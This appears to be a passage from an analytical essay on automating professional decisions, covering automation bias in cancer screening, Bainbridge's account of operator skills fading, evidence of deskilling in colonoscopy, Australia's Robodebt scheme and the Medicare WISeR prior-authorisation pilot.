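The true total is probably higher than this estimate, because people and machines tend to miss some of the same difficult cancers. But the hospital could not make even this rough estimate using only the 60 cancers the machine found. Automation bias can also destroy this check while the hospital still employs a radiologist. If the radiologist copied the machine, their answers would match exactly, and the formula would give an estimate of zero missed cancers.

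Hospitals can also check for missed cancers by waiting for them to appear, as the Swedish screening trial described earlier has now done. Sánchez reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. That is reassuring, although radiologists took part in both groups. This check is also slow, and it works only where mistakes eventually become visible. A wrongly refused benefit may never come to light if the applicant gives up.

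An organisation that wants to automate could keep a few professionals to decide a random 1% or 2% of cases without seeing the machine's answer. This would cost far less than reviewing every case, and the professionals would keep some of their skill.

### Skills that fade

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge observed that designers often regard industrial plant operators as unreliable and try to automate as much of their job as they can. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

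The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep close visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and it takes time to understand what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm may have only a minute or two.

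More reliable automation can make this worse. Suppose operators have to step in 100 times a year and fail 1% of the time, causing one accident a year. A more reliable system needs them only 10 times a year, but they are so out of practice that they fail 15% of the time, causing 1.5 accidents a year. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

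The problem can stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

The numbers in the example are invented, and automation has not had this effect everywhere. Commercial flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. Airlines also make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, the sort of investment Bainbridge recommended.

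The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced such AI. According to Sánchez, the study included only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The true drop is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

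The doctors may have watched less closely once they were used to prompts, rather than lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez searched four databases for direct evidence of deskilling among doctors who use AI and found only this study.

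Even if the drop is real, patients may gain overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points. Suppose AI adds 8.8 points when it is on, and using it regularly costs 6 points when it is off. If *u* is the share of examinations done with AI, patients as a group gain when

8.8*u* > 6(1 − *u*),

which means that *u* must be above about 41%. Patients examined without AI would still be worse off than before, and so would everyone on a day when the system failed.

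### Someone to answer for the decision

A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and the doctor can change it. The doctor can also lose their licence. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. The council can question doctors and stop them practising, but it cannot do either to software.

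This matters for safety even if nobody deserves punishment. An official who has to explain decisions to the people affected will hear about mistakes fairly early, one at a time. If those people can contact only a website or a call centre that reads out the result, their complaints may never reach anyone who can fix the problem.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed all of these protections at once. It sought repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on a simple average for its central calculation and did not use AI.

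Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that income evenly across the fortnights, which works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work for 13 fortnights and claims benefits. The tax record shows A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$800 of earnings in each of those 13 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight and claims back A$4,550 in total, although the student owes nothing.

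Before the scheme, government officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches with tax records a year. They could ask an employer for payslips and work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. From 2016 the system did most of this work by itself, and at one point it sent about 20,000 letters a week. People had to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If they could not find them, or did not reply, the system used the average.

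The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, regarded the removal of people as a key factor in the harm. Officers had sometimes used income averages themselves when they couldn't get payslips, but they usually looked for the payslips first. Manual review also limited how quickly wrong debts could go out, since an office that handles 20,000 cases a year cannot send 20,000 wrong debts in a week.

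Distrust of people on benefits played a part in the scheme. Ministers talked a great deal about welfare fraud, which the commission found to be minuscule, but there is little sign that they thought the officers were biased or incompetent. The officers were slow and expensive, and the government expected the scheme to save more than a billion dollars. The saving (*s* in the earlier sum) explains the choice better than a low opinion of the staff (*p′*).

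Some professionals noticed the errors. Colleen Taylor, an officer in the department, warned its head in 2017 that it was pursuing people for money they did not owe. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal might have led to a public judgment, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's incomes. By then, staff no longer had to approve each debt, though they could still object.

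The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts. The government had to return the money and compensate people at taxpayers' expense.

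### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The American case is less extreme and still unfolding. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. Under traditional Medicare, doctors mostly treat patients first and bill afterwards. Contractors manually review fewer than 1% of these claims, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

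On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must now either get advance approval for 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, or face a review before Medicare pays. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help review the requests. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the companies.

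Before WISeR, the main check was the treating doctor, who had examined the patient. CMS sets out reasons to distrust that check in *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by doing more. The notice cites an estimate that a quarter of American health spending is wasteful, and a study that linked as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse. It also reports that an earlier approval requirement, for non-emergency ambulance rides, reduced spending with no increase in hospital stays or deaths.

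Saving money is just as clearly a motive. The law behind the pilot exists to test ways to reduce spending without lowering the quality of care, and the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. In the notice, CMS was considering exempting doctors who get at least 90% of their requests approved, which could help to separate the two motives. CMS would have good reason to exempt these doctors if it were mainly worried about dishonest ones, but might prefer to keep checking everybody if it mainly wanted savings.

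Officially, WISeR is a decision aid. CMS (2025) says that "licensed clinicians, not machines" make the final decision to refuse a request, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they really do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records and found that two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. At ten minutes each, that would be about 3,300 hours of work, which six or seven full-time clinicians could do in that time. The number of refusals therefore doesn't prove that clinicians were approving them without proper review. A better test would be how often they reject a refusal that the software suggests.

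Figures from Texas raise more doubt about the first decisions. The companies' critics cite a *Washington Post* analysis, summarised by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), which found that 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after human review. More than half of the initial refusals were therefore reversed. Some of those refusals may not have been mistakes, because doctors may have supplied missing documents in the meantime. The 92% approval rate in private Medicare plans is a poor comparison, because CMS chose services for WISeR that it already suspected of waste.

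Much of the trouble so far has been administrative. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| State | Company | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
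| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Each company handles a whole state, so these failures are shared too. A broken portal in Ohio could delay everyone there who needed one of the 13 services, whereas a broken fax machine at one doctor's office delays only that office's patients. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that, until it was, it would approve every Ohio request automatically, without checking for wasteful treatment.

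Much of the burden fell on patients, who had to wait longer for care. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take one day for urgent cases and three for routine ones took 15 to 20 days, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *WISeR Snapshot Report*. Almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he made his first trip without knowing he needed approval. Doctors also faced paperwork and late payments. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, but some of the doctors' comments that EFF obtained describe patients crying in pain while they waited.

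CMS replies that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, ask to discuss it with another clinician, and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay. CMS's parent department also told GAO that the pilot was voluntary and left everyone's rights unchanged. GAO disagreed, because doctors in the six states cannot avoid having a company review these claims. Three of the companies' problems seemed to result from a rushed start, and Genzeon and Zyter said they had since fixed most of theirs. A problem such as a slow portal is not evidence that AI judges back pain worse than doctors do.

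The payment rules are a more lasting concern. The pilot began with a worry that doctors earn more by treating too much, but it gives the companies reviewing their requests a financial reason to refuse too many. A company is paid only for refusals that are not overturned on appeal, and a poor quality score reduces its payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF. If a company refuses 20% more requests than it should, nobody appeals, and its low score reduces its pay by 10%, it still earns 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much as an accurate company. CMS can threaten to withhold payments altogether, as it did with Innovaccer, but the ordinary penalty is too small to deter wrong refusals if few patients appeal.

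It is also hard to tell who is responsible for a refusal. When reporters asked the six companies about refusals, two directed them to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. CMS says that clinicians working for the companies make those decisions. A patient in Oklahoma can still ask their own doctor why an injection hasn't happened, but the doctor no longer has the authority to approve it.
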